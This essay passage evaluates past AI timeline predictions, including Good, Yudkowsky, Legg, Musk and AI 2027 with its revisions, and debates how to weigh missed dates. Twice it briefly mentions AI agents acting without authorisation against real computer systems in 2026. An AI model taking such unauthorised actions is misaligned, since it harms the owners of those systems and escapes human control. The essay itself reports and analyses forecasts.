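Musk posted his comment on Edge.org, underneath Lanier's talk, and it soon disappeared from the site. He said that he did not mean narrow AI and that people outside groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. His ten-year limit passed in November 2024 without a disaster caused by general AI. The AI agents that acted without authorisation against real computer systems did so in 2026, after his deadline. Strictly speaking, though, Musk put a date on "the risk" of something dangerous, which can be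 real even if nothing happens.

Legg's forecast is still open. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Its absence in 2018 hardly counts against him, and one outcome won't settle whether 50% was the right probability for 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Legg will have been somewhat too optimistic, but his figures allowed for a wait until 2050 or later.

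Of the eight forecasts, only Musk's and Legg's clearly came from people who were then warning the public or their colleagues about AI. Legg called it his number one risk for the century. Vinge is a borderline case because he listed human extinction among the possible results. Good wrote in 1965 that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he also thought that human survival depended on building it early. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that AI enthusiasts have named dates too early. Except for one man who has been both an enthusiast and a critic, it is poor evidence about people who warn of AI's dangers.

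### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology. He expected machines that could build things atom by atom to arrive "no later than 2010" and to wipe out humanity by default. He proposed preventing this with superintelligent AI, which the Singularity Institute initially set out to build. The institute's 2001 forecast was about the AI that its own small team would build.

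Ben Garfinkel collected these predictions in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people who hadn't studied the subject should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI risk for a long time. His own estimate of the risk this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

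Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought a biased sample was fair in this case because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes and had admirers who trusted him deeply. He also thought there was a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

Garfinkel regarded only the dates for nanotechnology and AI as clear failures. His most interesting other example is a forecast with no date. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described the likely path to advanced AI as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find some deep insights and write a program good enough to rewrite itself, without needing much computing power. Hanson thought that computing power and data would matter more. The leading models of 2026 needed enormous amounts of both, so Hanson was closer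 on that point. However, Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense knowledge that turned out to be a dead end.

Parts of Garfinkel's case are weaker than they look. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But his footnote gives Yudkowsky's actual reply, which was that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, after years of slower progress. Garfinkel also admits that he judged some of the institute's old technical papers without reading them properly. And he quotes the forecast of 2005 to 2020 without the caveat in the next sentence that "this is only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". This is the same kind of omission as leaving out Ng's "I don't know".

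Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has disowned this material. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name. That is a good reason to think he wouldn't make the same forecasts today, but they are still part of his record, just as Hinton's old estimate of 30 to 50 years is still part of his even though he changed his mind. Garfinkel thinks people's habits of thought at twenty are still informative, especially when the early belief resembles the later one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon destroy humanity.

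Garfinkel also complained, not quite accurately, that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of his misses. In the December 2021 essay that attacked Cotra's method, Yudkowsky quoted his own estimates from 1999, which were 2020 for AI and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology. He attributed them to "a certain teenaged futurist" and accepted that they were wrong. He said in his defense that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such things, but Good had already put a margin of error on his own predicted dates in 1959 and again in 1970.

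The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different reply in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better mainly because they make few big claims. In his view readers should correct for the overconfidence and still take Yudkowsky's general picture seriously. Ngo worked through an example about funding an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right. Suppose that Yudkowsky is 90% sure and everybody else gives him a 10% chance. Halving his confidence to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces

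0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would to a funder who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a decision in a field this uncertain.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the differences are often far larger. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing a catastrophic pandemic is only one ten-thousandth as valuable as it would otherwise be, because the work matters only if humanity survives AI. For someone who puts the danger below 50%, the value falls by less than half. The 99.99% was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's number, but he is right that an extreme probability can make every other plan look almost worthless. Ngo is right that old misses are a bad reason to ignore somebody's ideas, though they are a fairly good reason not to adopt their probabilities.

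Yudkowsky later stopped giving dates, and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". This avoids another missed date like 2010, but it also makes his timelines as hard to score as Brooks's "few hundred years". One exception is a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is an imperfect guide to his timelines, because Yudkowsky said he was partly trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

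Other proponents have given wide ranges instead. Legg gave probabilities for three different years, and Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Such forecasts are less dramatic and much more useful. They can still be wrong, but one year passing without AGI would not disprove them.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent before the end of 2027. Several newspapers later reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had postponed a confident prediction.

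The year 2027 in *AI 2027* was the mode, or single most likely year, not Kokotajlo's median forecast. On the day the scenario was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, gave his median as 2028 and other team members' medians as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post described the scenario as "80th percentile fast."

The mode of a forecast can come well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%, and there is a 70% chance that AGI won't exist at the end of 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, objects that journalists compared the old mode with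 newer medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The group, which also chose the title *AI 2027*, concedes that it hadn't published the older medians prominently.

The same post gives a history of two authors' median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
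|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By the standards of 2014, both men began as moderate skeptics. Lifland said he used to discount short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are inclined towards them. In 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. The early figures are partly reconstructions. For instance, the group inferred the 2070 date from the 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040.

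AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because it forecast that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 up to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

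In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when programming would be automated in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic surprised them. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. All of them came to expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

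The group's original estimate of the speed-up from AI itself, the main thing it corrected in December 2025, may have been closer to right than the correction. The agreement between three methods was weak evidence because the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they admit that they could have been biased towards confirming what they already thought.

The scenario also contained many smaller predictions, which its authors, like Brooks, graded themselves, though they did publish their failures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this figure to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project thought that the section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The prediction that China's government would by now have merged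 the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority seemed to be wrong. The group's largest measured error was about public opinion, where its chosen survey showed no increase in how much people thought about AI.

As of early December 2026 the main forecast is unresolved, and it may become harder to score. Since August the group's dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if AGI comes late, its members could say that this condition wasn't met. But by their own figures, the measures announced by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are too small to explain AGI still not having arrived in 2032. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a six-week delay in training one model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If Anthropic kept waiting 14 days before using each new model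 for research, that would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommended making law, would delay it by three and a half to five months.

### One rule for both sides

The next table applies the same rule to the main claims on each side. Each deadline is the latest date that the claim's wording allows. In the strict column, an event counts only if all of it happened, and AGI is defined as in the 2013 survey (doing most human jobs). In the loose column, the easiest version that someone could seriously defend is enough, so today's language models count as AGI, as they do for Chen and colleagues.

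| Claim | Event | Deadline | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over science | 1978 | Missed | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | Missed | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputer equal to a brain | 2010 | Missed | Met, counting speed alone |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2030 | Open | Open |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its own AI surpasses people | 2020 | Missed | Missed |
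| Legg, 2011 | AGI, with a 50% chance | 2028 | Open | Arrived in time |
| Musk, 2014 | Serious danger from general AI | November 2024 | Missed | Met, if a risk without harm counts |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence, in the likeliest year | 2027 | Open | Open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity | 2045 | Open | Open |
| Brooks's essay, 2014, read as a claim about AGI | No AGI | 2214 | Open | Wrong |
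| Brooks's email, 2014, read the same way | No AGI in Tegmark's lifetime | Tegmark's death | Open | Wrong |
| Ng, 2015 | No AI that turns evil | 2215 | Open | Wrong, if unauthorised actions count as evil |

Under the strict definitions, every failed prediction in the table gave an early date, and none of the skeptics' predictions has failed. This was inevitable because early dates pass first.

Loose definitions make it easier to call the skeptics wrong, but they also produce verdicts that most people would find silly. A critic who says that Ng was wrong because AI agents have misbehaved is using a very loose standard for "evil". By an equally loose standard, Musk was right in 2014 even if nothing dangerous had ever happened. The loose definition of AGI is easier to defend, and it makes the largest difference to the verdicts on Brooks and Legg. The dates given by Good and the Singularity Institute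 were wrong under any definition, because no machine of 1978, 2004 or 2020 comes close to what they described.

The table treats confident and tentative claims alike, which is unfair to the tentative ones. Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. If it does, his forecast will be far worse than Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 would be if that year passed without it.

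### Whether an early date is the safer mistake

Some proponents say that their misses matter less than skeptics' misses, because preparing for AGI twenty years too early would waste some money and effort, while preparing twenty years too late could be catastrophic. On this view, Good's predicted date of 1978 was a much smaller error than Brooks's "centuries" would be if it proved wrong.

The argument is sound as a reason to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared costs $20 billion. Preparing is then worth it whenever the chance of AGI in the period is above 5%, so a funder who puts that chance at 6% and one who puts it at 60% should both pay.

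For the same reason, the argument doesn't justify naming an earlier date. Being late would be so harmful that even a 6% chance justifies acting, so a forecaster who believes 6% has no need to say 60%. A householder can be sensible to buy fire insurance and still be wrong to predict that her house will probably burn down this year. Both proponents and skeptics should therefore be judged separately on accuracy and prudence.

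Early dates can do harm too. Garfinkel lists three harms of exaggerating the danger: people neglect other risks, newcomers become anxious or alienated, and outsiders stop listening. The early history of the Singularity Institute is a stronger example. Because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, he wanted superintelligent AI to come first, and the institute tried to build it as fast as possible. He later recognised that the institute's early plans underestimated how hard it would be to make such an AI safe. If the team had been as capable as it hoped, the false alarm about nanotechnology could have led it to rush superintelligent AI, the technology Yudkowsky now fears most.

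### Whether repeated misses discredit today's forecasts

Skeptics cite missed dates as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, and below the chance that the Green politician Jill Stein would win the American presidency in 2028. Bouchard's reasons included several recent predictions that had failed. Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, companies had long ago promised driverless cars, and Amodei had said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by that September at the latest.

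These missed dates show that people who build AI can be badly wrong about how soon it will do a particular job, and that a chief executive's confident date deserves some skepticism. They count most against the person who made the prediction, especially if that person is using the same method again.

The missed dates can't show that AGI is far away, because they would be just as wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130.

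At the start of each of the three twenty-year periods between 1960 and 2020, somebody predicted human-level AI by the end of the period. All three predictions failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases where we have no other information, gives a rough estimate of how much weight this record deserves on its own. After *n* failures, the rule puts the next attempt's chance of success at 1 in *n* + 2, which is 1 in 5 after three failures. The choice of twenty-year periods is arbitrary, and anyone who has followed AI has other information. Still, a record like this supports doubt about human-level AI in the next twenty years, though it falls far short of justifying odds of a thousand to one against it in the next seven.

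Bouchard's other arguments were mainly that language models memorise more than they reason, fail at long practical tasks and have produced no new scientific ideas. Those are much better reasons than other people's missed dates, because new evidence can test them. Much of the evidence since October 2025 has gone against these arguments, including the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's help with prime numbers. Amodei's forecast was wrong more about the date than about the direction. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at programming in September 2025 and four times as fast the following April. The employees probably overestimate the effect, but it would be odd to treat the missed forecast as evidence that AI can't program.

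Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bouchard with a thought experiment. In 2018 hardly anybody had heard of large language models, and a prediction that they would pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems within seven years would have sounded absurd. Byrnes concluded that nobody should be so sure how long a new kind of AI needs to go from obscurity to AGI. Bouchard answered that AGI had still not arrived after those seven years, and that even optimists expected to wait at least two more. His answer is fair and may make nine to fourteen years a better guess than seven, but it doesn't justify a figure below 0.1%.

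Bouchard was "upwards of 95%" confident in that figure, but the remaining doubt undermines it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Bouchard has misjudged the problem, and that in that case the chance of AGI by 2032 is 10%. That adds half a percentage point, which brings the overall probability to about 0.6%, at least six times what Bouchard stated. To stay below 0.1%, Bouchard would have to be almost certain of being right. Brooks claimed that level of certainty to Tegmark, and Garfinkel objected to it in Yudkowsky.

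Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the industry's promises about AGI extend into an undefined future and are therefore nearly impossible to verify. This is true of much that companies say about transforming civilisation, and equally true of a skeptic's "centuries". But Good, the Singularity Institute and *AI 2027* named years, so their forecasts either have already been shown to be wrong or can be checked before long.
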